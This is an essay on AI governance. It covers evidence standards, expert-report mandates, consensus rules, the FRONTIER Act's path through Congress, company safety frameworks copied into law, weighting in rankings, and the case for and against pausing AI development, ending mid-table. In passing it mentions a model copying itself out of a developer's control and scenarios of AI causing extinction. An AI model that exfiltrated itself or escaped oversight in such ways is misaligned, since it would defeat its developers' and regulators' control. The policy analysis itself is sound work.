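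Some institutions will not consider a rule until research has shown the harm it would prevent. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he insisted that any solution be informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. No such analysis existed, and he did not specify what it would have to show.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticise this kind of demand in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They call evidence irreplaceable but argue that a high standard of proof makes governments neglect some risks more than others. Harms are easier to document when they have happened before and are simple to measure. Developers also control much of the data and fund or employ many of the researchers. The risks left undocumented are therefore the new ones, the diffuse ones and those that only a developer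 could have studied.

The historical examples are tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries asked for more research to delay rules. These examples show that a call for evidence can be a tactic, but not that it is one in a given AI debate. The comparison is also loose, because scientists had strong evidence on smoking by 1965 and have nothing comparable on loss of control over AI.

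Casper and his co-authors conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and find that seven jurisdictions, among them the EU, China and the United States, could do much more. Pursuing these goals addresses a circular problem in which a government that lacks evidence of danger does not require incident reports, and so continues to lack evidence.

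People who want strong evidence before a rule have good arguments too. Rules are hard to undo, and legislatures can pass bad ones in response to a vivid story. A law aimed at the wrong danger also uses up inspectors' time and political goodwill that a better law will need. The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other academics who called for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy in 2024 wanted developers to be more transparent, partly to produce that evidence.

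The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments support, describes an "evidence dilemma". As Gaikwad and colleagues summarize it, acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Collecting evidence first is reasonable if the danger grows slowly enough for officials to read the reports and respond, but not if a single training run could cause a disaster, which people who want a pause believe is possible. Disclosure is easy to try and reverse, whereas the most convincing evidence for a pause would be the disaster it is meant to prevent. An evidence standard therefore suits disclosure much better than it suits a pause.

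A reader can check whether an institution applies its standard fairly by looking at what it required for the options it kept. If officials require peer-reviewed proof that a model could help build a weapon but accept a trade association's word that a rule would drive companies abroad, they are holding the two sides to different standards.

### Advice that may not recommend

The International AI Safety Report also shows how a mandate can keep options out. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The experts' mandate was to summarize the science on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to reduce them, without recommending policies.

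Bengio had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. As chair, he could not put that recommendation in the report, no matter how many of his co-authors agreed with him.

The restriction has a sound purpose, which is to let governments that disagree about policy use the same evidence. China and the United States would probably not have nominated people to the same panel if it could have told them what laws to pass. A minister who dislikes licensing can still trust a chapter on cyberattacks if it doesn't call for licences. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar rule, and governments that disagree about carbon taxes cite the same temperature records.

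A problem arises when an official uses such a report as a list of what can be done. The 2025 edition's part on managing risk covers technical methods that developers use, such as testing models, monitoring them and training them to refuse harmful requests. An official who copies these into a briefing has a list with no bans, treaties or liability rules, and can truthfully say that it came from the leading international review. Those measures are missing because they fell outside the question that governments had put to the experts, not because the experts rejected them.

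A reader should check an expert body's terms of reference before treating its silence on a policy as a judgement. If those terms forbid recommendations, the body's silence on a pause in AI development is not evidence against one. The experts' own articles and testimony are a better guide to what they would advise.

### Decisions by consensus

Since 2014, states have met at the UN in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The members agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. At a review conference in December 2021, many members wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but others, including Russia, India and the United States, were opposed, and the members agreed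 only to continue the talks.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold additional consultations on the subject in New York. Three objections would have blocked the proposal in Geneva, so an option's standing can depend heavily on the voting rule. The vote was only for talks, though, and some of the states that supported it would probably oppose a ban.

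Requiring consensus also changes what diplomats propose, because they leave out clauses that even one government would reject. The group's agreed reports then contain only what the most reluctant member would accept. Readers can find the other options, including proposals for outright prohibitions, in the working papers that individual governments submit.

The argument for consensus is that a weapons treaty does little without the states that build the weapons. In 1997 governments frustrated with the same convention negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside it. Most of the world joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. That ban still protects people in every country that gives up landmines, whereas a treaty against superintelligence that left out the United States and China would leave most of the danger in place. For that option, a consensus rule is therefore less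 of a drawback than it seems.

### Which committee gets the bill

In the US House of Representatives, each committee has authority over certain subjects, and its chair largely decides which bills get a hearing. A bill that covers several subjects may have to pass through several committees and can stall in any of them.

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered safety rules for the largest developers, research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training and workforce programmes. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 single-subject bills to suit the committees. The Science Committee approved its share in July,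 but none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. (Saxena's article is unclear on whether it is one of the 11 or a twelfth.) The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, after which the House might reassemble the pieces and vote on them in December.

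By late November the bill was being rewritten. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. The article mentions no hearing and notes that the new text was still unpublished. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. On 2 December Keith wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. On the six-step scale, the original bill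 is "formally proposed" and the rewrite is "discussed". Both will have to be introduced afresh in January, because bills lapse when a Congress ends.

Splitting the draft let the easier parts advance but removed a reason to support the harder one. A member who wanted money for AI research no longer had to accept audits to get it. Committee rules only partly explain the safety bill's slow progress, though. Its sponsors introduced it shortly before the August recess, and the clause on state laws would have caused a fight in any committee.

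Breaking up a large bill can also hide options. News reports mostly describe the FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, as a bill about transparency and audits. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* points out that it would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power to pause a single developer needs its own entry in the record because it counts against the claim that no serious bill would allow AI development to be stopped.

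A single committee for AI would end divided authority. Lau and colleagues note that some of the incoming committee leaders are reportedly lobbying against one to protect the jurisdictions they are about to inherit.

### How company frameworks became law

People who draft rules under time pressure start from an existing text. Gaikwad and colleagues cite organizational theory, which holds that institutions under uncertainty "search near existing solutions" and reuse their routines. In AI policy, the nearest existing solution was a document the companies had written for themselves.

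Anthropic published its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks by May 2024, when sixteen companies in Seoul promised to do the same. Legislators then made such frameworks a legal duty.

| Text | Date | Safety plan | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | Companies promise to publish a framework | 16 signatories |
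| California's SB 53, in force | September 2025 | Developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Utah's HB 286, failed | Early 2026 | Developers would publish a public safety plan | The same two thresholds |
| Great American AI Act, draft | June 2026 | Developers would publish a "frontier AI framework" and undergo audits | The most powerful models, with revenue above $500 million |
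| FRONTIER Act, introduced | July 2026 | Developers would have risk-management frameworks and audits | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with duties that vary by size |

The details of the two 2026 proposals from Congress and of the Utah bill come from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). SB 53 and the Great American AI Act also define a catastrophe using the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft bill, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Drafters are unlikely to have chosen the same figures independently, so the match is strong evidence of copying, although it does not show who persuaded whom.

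Copying a company's framework gives a state legislator with two assistants a workable bill, with wording that lawyers have tested and rules that developers already know how to follow. But the drafter also inherits any gaps the company had no reason to fill. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that these frameworks concentrate on prevention, with tests for dangerous abilities and conditions for release. They contain little about how developers, cloud providers and governments would work together if prevention failed, for example if a model copied itself out of a company's control but then did nothing obviously harmful. Mengesha attributes this gap to incentives, since the company would pay for the preparation and everyone else would share the benefit.

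He proposes a public registry where all of these parties would file advance plans for what they would do in a given emergency. Nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness have comparable arrangements. But none of the bills in the table was based on such a registry, probably because no company had written one that a drafter could copy.

A framework also lets the developer make the most important choice, how much risk is too much. Under SB 53, the developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. Under licensing, the state sets the standard. A legislator who starts from the template may not notice that she has already chosen a framework over licensing.

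Still, legislators can add to a template. The June 2026 draft would send in licensed independent auditors every six months, with full access to a developer's records, staff and systems, and fine companies up to $1 million per violation per day, terms no company had volunteered for. Comparing a bill with its source framework shows what legislators added, and those additions are usually the parts to watch when lobbying begins.

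### Rankings that depend on the weights

An appraisal often ends in a ranking, which can look like a fact about the options even though it depends on how much weight the officials gave each criterion. Andy Stirling, a researcher on science policy at the University of Sussex, has argued against such rankings for decades. In "Keep it complex", a 2010 article in *Nature*, he asked experts to give "plural and conditional" advice that states which options come out best under which assumptions. He pointed to studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy sources. Individual studies gave narrow, confident estimates, but they disagreed with each other so much that a government could find support for almost any order of preference.

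An invented example with two options shows what his method adds. Officials score yearly audits and a pause from 0 to 10 on ease of implementation and on risk reduction. Audits get 8 for ease and 4 for risk reduction. The pause gets 3 and 9. Let *w* be the weight on ease, between 0 and 1, so that risk reduction gets the rest, 1 − *w*. The totals are:

- audits: 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*
- pause: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

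They are equal when 4 + 4*w* = 9 − 6*w*, which gives *w* = 0.5.

| Weight on ease | Audits | Pause | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 7.8 | Pause |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 4.2 | Audits |

If a report prints only the last row, the minister sees only that audits beat a pause by three points. But the officials found that audits win if ease matters more than risk reduction, and the minister should decide how much each matters.

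People can also dispute the scores. Suppose a critic argues that a pause would reduce risk much less than the officials think, because developers abroad would carry on, and lowers its risk-reduction score from 9 to 6. The pause's total becomes 6 − 3*w*, and audits now win whenever ease gets more than about 0.29 of the weight. Evidence on foreign developers could settle this factual disagreement, but no study will settle the disagreement over *w*, which is about values. Showing the scores and weights separately helps participants see which of the two they disagree about.

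A weight is also meaningless until people know what range each scale covers. If 10 for risk reduction means preventing human extinction and 10 for ease means saving a ministry a year of drafting, equal weights would be bizarre. In swing weighting, people avoid this problem by comparing the value of moving from the bottom to the top of each scale. The UK government accepts that method, with an expert facilitator, for complex technical choices on a long list. It advises against simple weighting and scoring of the kind in this example, because the numbers lack an objective basis and can make a decision less transparent.

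Stirling's approach is of little use unless it is applied early. Suppose the officials had set a critical success factor that an option must score at least 4 for ease. The pause scored 3, so it would have been cut from the long list, and no later change to the weights could have brought it back. British officials must calculate switching values, meaning how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being good value, but only for options already on the short list. Someone checking an exclusion should apply the same test to the pass mark and ask which options would have survived if it had been 3.

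Officials may still need to give one recommendation. A minister has to decide, often by a date set by a budget or a parliamentary timetable, and six rankings under different weights may only delay her or let her pick the weights that justify what she already wanted. A single recommendation also makes officials answerable for their advice, because they can't be shown to be wrong if they recommend every option under some assumption. They can give one recommendation and still show how it depends on the weights: "We recommend yearly audits. If you give risk reduction more than half the weight, our scores favour a pause."

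## Judging whether an option was excluded for good reason

Knowing what removed an option does not settle whether it should have been removed. A useful starting point is Kingdon's work on which proposals specialists keep alive and which they drop. In his account, the surviving proposals tend to be ones that the people who would run them think are workable, that fit the specialists' values, and that look able to get past the constraints the specialists anticipate, such as a tight budget, a hostile public or reluctant politicians. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide*, restate these "criteria for survival" as technical feasibility, affordability, fit with the specialists' values and a likely majority.

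Unlike the other tests, the test of a likely majority requires predicting what other people will accept. A civil servant who drops a proposal for an AI pause because she expects her minister to refuse it has learned nothing about the pause itself, and nobody finds out whether the minister would have refused.

The criteria for excluding options also vary between countries. Herweg and colleagues argue that in autocracies the leader's approval outweighs everything else, and technical feasibility may count for less. Someone who says Beijing would never agree to a pause is therefore predicting what a handful of people will do, and opinion polls can't help with that prediction.

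### "It would not work" and "it could not pass"

An official who calls a pause "unrealistic" may mean that it would fail if governments adopted it, or that governments will not adopt it. These claims need different evidence. Prohibition, for example, passed and then failed, but many economists think a high carbon tax would work even though few legislatures will vote for one.

Whether an option would work and whether governments would accept it affect each other. Senators are unlikely to ratify a treaty if nobody can tell whether the other side is cheating, so better inspection technology can make a politically impossible treaty possible, though still difficult. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) makes this case for spending on verification now. It also finds that some agreements would remain hard to reach, such as detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons,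 because states would not let rivals inspect them. It is still best to ask whether an option would work if the necessary governments signed up before asking whether they would.

Some critics reject a pause because they do not believe in the danger. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Anyone who holds that view can reject a pause without discussing enforcement. In a 2026 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, suggests asking such critics what would change their minds about the risk, and what they would think of restraint if their minds did change. Their answer to the second question shows whether their practical objections matter to them.

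### The case against a pause

Carlsmith supports restraint, but he sets out the objections to it more carefully than many of its opponents do.

The most obvious objection to an international halt on AI development is that it would be hard to enforce. A national government can order the companies on its territory to stop, but nobody has that authority over states, and a state can sign a treaty and cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. If a country expelled the inspectors and restarted its data centres, the others would have to accept this or attack the data centres and risk war between nuclear powers.

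Research into better algorithms is much easier to hide from inspectors than a large data centre. To be certain that nobody was doing it, governments would have to watch researchers all over the world, and Carlsmith calls the necessary surveillance "extremely scary". Whoever ran the surveillance would also control access to what may be the most valuable technology in history, and a later leader could abuse that power.

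Better algorithms also weaken any limit on computing power over time. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computation required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. If progress continues at that rate after the leading developers stop, a secret project with a fraction *f* of their computing power catches up in 8 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*f*) months. This is about 27 months with a tenth of their computing power and about 53 with a hundredth. If the required computation halves every five months instead, a project with a tenth of the computing power catches up in 17 months.

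Democracies may lose their lead over rival states during a pause, and an authoritarian government that overtook them might use AI to make its dominance permanent. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. Pausing every country at once would not fully avoid it, because a pause is supposed to end. An international body would then have to examine how the next American model works before approving it, and the United States would assume that any Chinese staff were passing the details to China.

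Finally, delay may mean more deaths, because about 60 million people die each year and a safe superintelligence might save many of them. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularise the dangers of superintelligence, argued in 2026 that if only people alive today count, a pause of more than a few years is rarely worth it. His argument holds even when the initial risk of disaster is very high, because the value of waiting depends on how quickly that risk falls.

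### Building the brakes

Carlsmith wants governments to acquire the ability to restrain AI development in case they need it, which he calls "building the brakes". He does not argue for an immediate worldwide halt. He thinks of restraint more as a series of checkpoints than as one long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new stage, and officials would keep weighing the benefits of further delay against its drawbacks.

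Carlsmith responds to doubts about enforcement by arguing that frontier AI depends on equipment that is hard to hide. A few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, dominate the supply chain for the most advanced chips, and large training runs use data centres with enormous power supplies. Engineers have proposed several ways to check what chips are doing, including built-in security features and attached monitoring devices. Carlsmith judges that a large coalition of states could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building an AI capable of ending the world.

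A short pause would also need less surveillance. If a secret project with little computing power takes two to four years to catch up, governments can get those years by monitoring chips, without monitoring researchers. They could lower the limit on computation as algorithms improved, and those improvements would probably slow anyway, since researchers need computing power for their experiments. Governments have used ordinary laws to hold back other technologies, such as human genetic modification, although a Chinese scientist did it once before the police arrested him. But countries never expected genetic modification to bring the economic and military gains that people expect from AI, and AI models, unlike modified embryos, can be copied over the internet.

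The reply about rivals is a game theory argument. Carlsmith shows that the AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though people often describe it as one. For example, the chance of extinction might be 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence alone, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly.

To see what follows, put invented values on the outcomes for your country: 100 for a world it leads, 40 for a world its rival leads, 70 for a world they share, and 0 for extinction. If both race, assume that each is equally likely to finish first. Multiplying each value by the chance of surviving to enjoy it gives these results:

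| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| You race | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | half of 50 plus half of 16 = 33 |

Racing is the better choice if your rival races (33 versus 16), and holding back is better if your rival holds back (63 versus 50). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both racing and both holding back are stable, so the result depends on what each side expects the other to do. A government that announces that China will certainly cheat makes that more likely to happen.

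This reply holds only for some values in the table. If a shared world is worth less than about 56 to your country, racing alone becomes the better choice. A government that thinks there is no risk of extinction would also race, since it would compare a payoff of 100 with one of 70. Carlsmith accepts that real governments may hold such beliefs. Whether the reply works in practice therefore depends on what officials in Washington and Beijing believe about the danger, which nobody can learn from the matrix.

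He answers the argument about lost benefits with rough figures. About sixty million of the world's eight billion people die each year, a yearly risk of 0.75 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would end all other deaths at once, another year of waiting is worth it for people alive now if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. He puts the yearly risk that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation at 0.1 per cent, so a much smaller reduction in AI risk would justify the wait for civilisation as a whole. He expects the first few years of a pause to meet both thresholds easily, but not necessarily the later decades.

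This arithmetic also weakens some campaigners' arguments. If the total risk from AI were only 0.5 per cent, no pause could reduce it by 0.75 percentage points. Anyone who demands formal proof of safety before work resumes may be asking people to accept other dangers for decades in return for very little added safety.

### Plan A

Another way to test whether a policy would work is to write out, year by year, how it might succeed. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) does this for a slowdown called Plan A. The group, which includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an unchecked race ends in extinction or in a few people holding all the power.

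In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. All AI research becomes public so that each side can see what the other is doing, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each government could also destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapsed, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". Even with the slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

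The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not its best guess about the future. Kokotajlo made the same point in an interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). A detailed story in which a policy succeeds, such as Plan A, is evidence that the policy's parts fit together, but not that governments will adopt it.

Writing the story exposes weak points that a slogan would hide. One is that the research is open, which helps governments check on each other but also lets any secret project read the results. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a defender of the plan replies that algorithms spread but chips do not, so the plan lets computing power grow while strictly limiting progress in algorithms. The discussion also covers a covert project with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI. That figure does not account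 for the chance that inspectors would find the project. The plan's defenders think they very probably would, but are less confident of this than of the detection methods they expect by 2040.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the size of training runs, while people kept using today's safe systems. Limiting research would deprive a secret project of new ideas, but it would also require the kind of monitoring that makes people fear a pause.

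Dave Friedman argues in his blog post *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification is the easier half of the problem. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites and who sets the limits. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington is likely to refuse those concessions. If the deal preserved America's lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. This is a serious objection, though the Cold War rivals overcame similar disagreements in their arms treaties, usually when neither side expected to win outright.

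*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports public knowledge of how companies train AI but argues that the plan is only half a deal, because it details how governments would see each other's computing power but includes no procedures for making decisions. An official drafting a treaty from the plan would still have to settle who votes on the next increase in capability and what happens after a tie.

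Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, responds to critics in general in *Introducing Plan A*. He says people should ask any politician with an AI proposal where it would lead, and whether that is as good as Plan A. This is reasonable, because anyone who considers everything that could go wrong with a pause should do the same for business as usual. But a pause may still be unenforceable even if the alternative is bad.

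### Which objections are left

Whether a pause would work depends on who stops and for how long, so "a pause would not work" is too broad a claim to be true or false.

| Version of a pause | Most serious remaining objection | Verdict on "it would not work" |
|---|---|---|
| One country alone, for several years | Developers elsewhere continue | Probably right, unless the country has a long lead and pauses only while it lasts |
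| The United States, China and their allies limit large training runs for two to four years | They may not agree on how to end it | Unproven, and weaker than people often assume |
| A worldwide halt for several decades | Algorithms improve until small, hidden projects become dangerous | Probably right with current methods of verification |

Carlsmith thinks algorithmic progress might make a pause of decades unworkable. He also has no good answer for how to approve new models without revealing their secrets. This is less of a problem inside one country, where a neutral regulator can read a company's files without passing them to competitors, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft they do not build. The concern about concentrated power is stronger if a pause leads to a single world project, or to one country enforcing the rules by military dominance.

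An official can use these distinctions to check the reasons recorded in a file. Hidden research is a sound reason to reject a decades-long global halt. It does not fit a two-year limit on the largest training runs, so if the limit was rejected for that reason, somebody should appraise it separately.

### "It could not pass" as a forecast

A claim that a measure has no chance of becoming law is a forecast, but people rarely state it precisely enough to check. A checkable version includes an institution, a deadline and a probability, such as "There is a 10 per cent chance that either chamber of Congress will pass a bill allowing the government to halt a frontier training run before January 2029." A ministry that kept such forecasts for ten years would know how far to trust its advisers' judgment of what can pass. Forecasters often score themselves by squaring the difference between the probability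 they gave and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a measure passes, someone who called it impossible gets 1, the worst possible score, and someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance gets 0.81.

The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before the two leaders met in September, adds "Don't count them out either." That wording is still vague, but unlike "impossible," it allows that a slowdown could be unlikely and still worth preparing for.

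Holly Elmore's *Overton window shift amnesia* (June 2026) is an informal record of failed forecasts she heard when she began organising PauseAI US about three years earlier. She recalls AI safety experts in Berkeley telling her that a pause was all but impossible, that voters did not care enough about AI, and that extinction was too strange a subject for a mass movement. Others in the technology world told her that nobody could stop progress.

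She compares these predictions with recent events. Mitt Romney, a former senator and presidential candidate, had just called extinction risk from AI the country's "highest and most urgent national priority". The White House had used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model, a step she calls a partial pause. A former White House AI adviser who had wanted to "let the private sector cook" had shared an article saying that development should stop if the companies' own warnings were true.

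Elmore campaigns for a pause, and she chose the examples. She relies on her memory of what unnamed people said. Romney had already left office. The export controls took models out of public use, but training could continue, so "partial pause" is a generous description. She also says, without naming a poll, that Americans now rank AI danger above abortion and guns. A complete record would include the predictions that held up. For example, the experts who doubted that Congress would legislate a pause by 2026 were right.

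Her evidence undermines the experts' confidence more than their conclusion. They thought mainstream politicians would not discuss extinction, and some now do. But she goes further and writes that a pause will feel impossible until it feels inevitable. Same-sex marriage, her main example, felt impossible before it became law. Many causes that never succeeded also felt impossible, but people remember fewer of them.

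### Silence as a cause of impossibility

Advocates of strong rules disagree about whether to ask for what they really want. In a 2023 post, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour describe reasoning they had met repeatedly in the AI safety community. Someone thinks stopping progress towards human-level AI would be best, but decides that this is infeasible and that calling for it would make her less credible on smaller measures. She then argues in public only for the smaller measures, while avoiding outright lies.

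Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because listeners come away with a false idea of what she believes. They also argue that it is self-defeating. When they told politicians that development should stop, the politicians replied that most safety experts disagreed. They told the quiet experts, "YOU ARE the Overton window." They particularly blamed responsible scaling policies, the companies' voluntary safety frameworks, because supporters presented them as a middle ground and made a moratorium look extreme.

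One reader objected in the comments that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. A person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as she does not hide her preference for $20 elsewhere. Another reader asked whether most people at the companies and foundations believed that all progress should stop. If they did not, accusing them of secret dishonesty would turn an ordinary disagreement into a scandal.

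Argument cannot settle whether an option was excluded for good reason. Social pressure can lead people to voice views they do not hold, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Kuran used the idea to explain why the collapse of communism in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part.

To illustrate his mechanism, suppose ten advisers privately favour a pause. The first will say so regardless of the others, the second will say so once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. The first speaks, the second follows, and soon all ten have spoken. Now suppose the second adviser is slightly more timid and waits for two people. The first speaks and nobody follows. All ten still privately favour a pause, but a minister would now hear only one of them say so, and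 that adviser would seem eccentric.

Kuran's theory therefore gives a reason not to treat silence as rejection, but silence isn't evidence of hidden support either, since a room in which nine advisers oppose a pause would look the same. Anonymous surveys can distinguish the two, and so can interviews with people who have changed jobs and no longer need their old colleagues' approval. An official can also ask each adviser to answer two questions in writing before seeing the others' answers: whether the option would work, and whether it could pass. Some advisers may answer yes to the first and no to the second, a view they would probably have kept to themselves in a meeting.

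### Overreach as a waste of influence

Anton Leicht gives the opposite advice in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025). He argues that advocates had early success because politicians knew little about AI and welcomed neutral experts. By 2025, politicians thought they understood the subject, and many associated AI safety with Democrats and the fight over SB 1047. Advocates now had to compete for attention like any other lobby, with little to offer in return.

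Leicht looks for three sources of political strength and finds none. Voters tell pollsters they support safety rules but do not rank the issue among their priorities. Neither party had made AI safety part of its programme. Congress quietly passes some measures with votes from both parties, but only if they are cheap, and many safety proposals are expensive. Leicht concludes that advocates should save their influence. He warns them against small victories that would link them to unpopular laws, including another California bill like SB 1047.

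California's SB 53 became a template for federal bills with sponsors from both parties, which counts against his expectation that state laws of this kind would bring little benefit. But none of those bills had passed by the start of December, and the dispute over whether to override state laws is the kind of backlash he predicted.

Leicht is partly describing a different audience from Leahy and Alfour. An adviser who meets the same committee staff every month has a reputation to lose, and if she makes a demand they consider absurd, they may stop listening to her about audits. A campaigner who has never had access has much less to lose. ControlAI, a campaign group that Alfour works with, says that more than a hundred British lawmakers support its call for binding rules on superintelligence, so candour does not always alienate lawmakers. Research on radical flanks, the parts of a movement that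 demand the most, has found that they can help or harm their moderate allies.

### What polls asked

Polls can help show whether the public would accept a pause, but the results depend heavily on the question. In an October 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, 64 per cent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI "until it is proven safe and controllable" or that nobody ever should. A newspaper that reported this as majority support for a ban would be combining two separate policy options, a prohibition until a condition is met and a permanent one.

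In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty per cent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Nine per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if it meant fewer rules. The answers are more informative because the question included this trade-off. But neither option mentioned a pause, and someone worried only about stolen bank details could choose the first.

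Surveys that asked directly about a pause found smaller majorities. In American polls from 2023, 51 to 61 per cent supported one, depending on the wording, and 19 to 25 per cent opposed it. Support was lowest in the more neutrally worded survey, in which a fifth of respondents took neither side.

Leicht's objection is about salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they vote. A politician can ignore a measure with 80 per cent support if nobody will vote against her for it. The exit poll from the November 2026 midterms suggests that AI now influences many votes, but its wording grouped AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity prices or noise. Some of these voters may want to stop a data centre near their homes but have no opinion on superintelligence.

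A proper poll on a pause would describe who has to stop, for how long, and what would be lost. It would then give respondents the best argument on each side, measure how many changed their minds, and ask whether the issue could change their vote. If support fell from 60 to 35 per cent after people heard the argument about China, there would be some evidence for the claim that a pause could not pass.

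### Politicians who misjudge their voters

Polls are also of limited use if politicians do not believe them. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron used surveys of 3,765 American state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014 to compare what politicians thought voters believed with voters' actual opinions. Across nine issues, politicians from both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors. Broockman and Skovron suggested in their 2018 article that politicians judge public opinion by the people who contact them, and that Republican citizens had been contacting them more often.

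None of the nine issues was AI, and AI policy does not divide neatly along conservative and liberal lines, so politicians may not make the same mistake about a pause. The explanation could still apply. A legislator who hears about AI mainly from companies and investors may think her district is more enthusiastic about it than it is. One who has just received a thousand emails from a campaign group may make the opposite mistake. A legislator who says her voters would never accept a policy is guessing, and a local poll can check her guess.

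Good data may not be enough to correct legislators' guesses about public opinion. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators free figures on their constituents' opinions. In a 2021 article, they reported that only 11 per cent looked at the figures, and that those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards.

### The price of keeping an option under study

Preparing for a pause can be worth the money even if a government does not expect to need one. Suppose, for illustration, that preparation costs 1 unit, which pays for lawyers to draft the powers, engineers to test inspection methods, and officials to practise using both. Suppose also that being ready is worth 40 units if the country later needs a pause. If *p* is the chance that the need arises before the preparation goes out of date, the expected gain is 40*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is greater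 than 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.

An official who puts the chance of needing a pause at 5 per cent should still pay for the preparation. "We will probably never need this" is a poor reason to stop studying an option when being unprepared would be much worse than preparing unnecessarily.

Public advocacy can add a political loss, *c*, which changes the condition to *p* > (1 + *c*)/40. Suppose an audit law is worth 30 units, and campaigning for a pause makes it 10 percentage points less likely to pass. The expected loss is 3 units, so the chance that a pause will be needed must exceed 10 per cent. If the government would use its new power only half the time it was needed, readiness is worth 20 units instead of 40, and the threshold doubles to 20 per cent. But demanding a pause might also make the audit law look moderate and help it pass.

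| Situation | Net cost | Value if needed | Chance of need must exceed |
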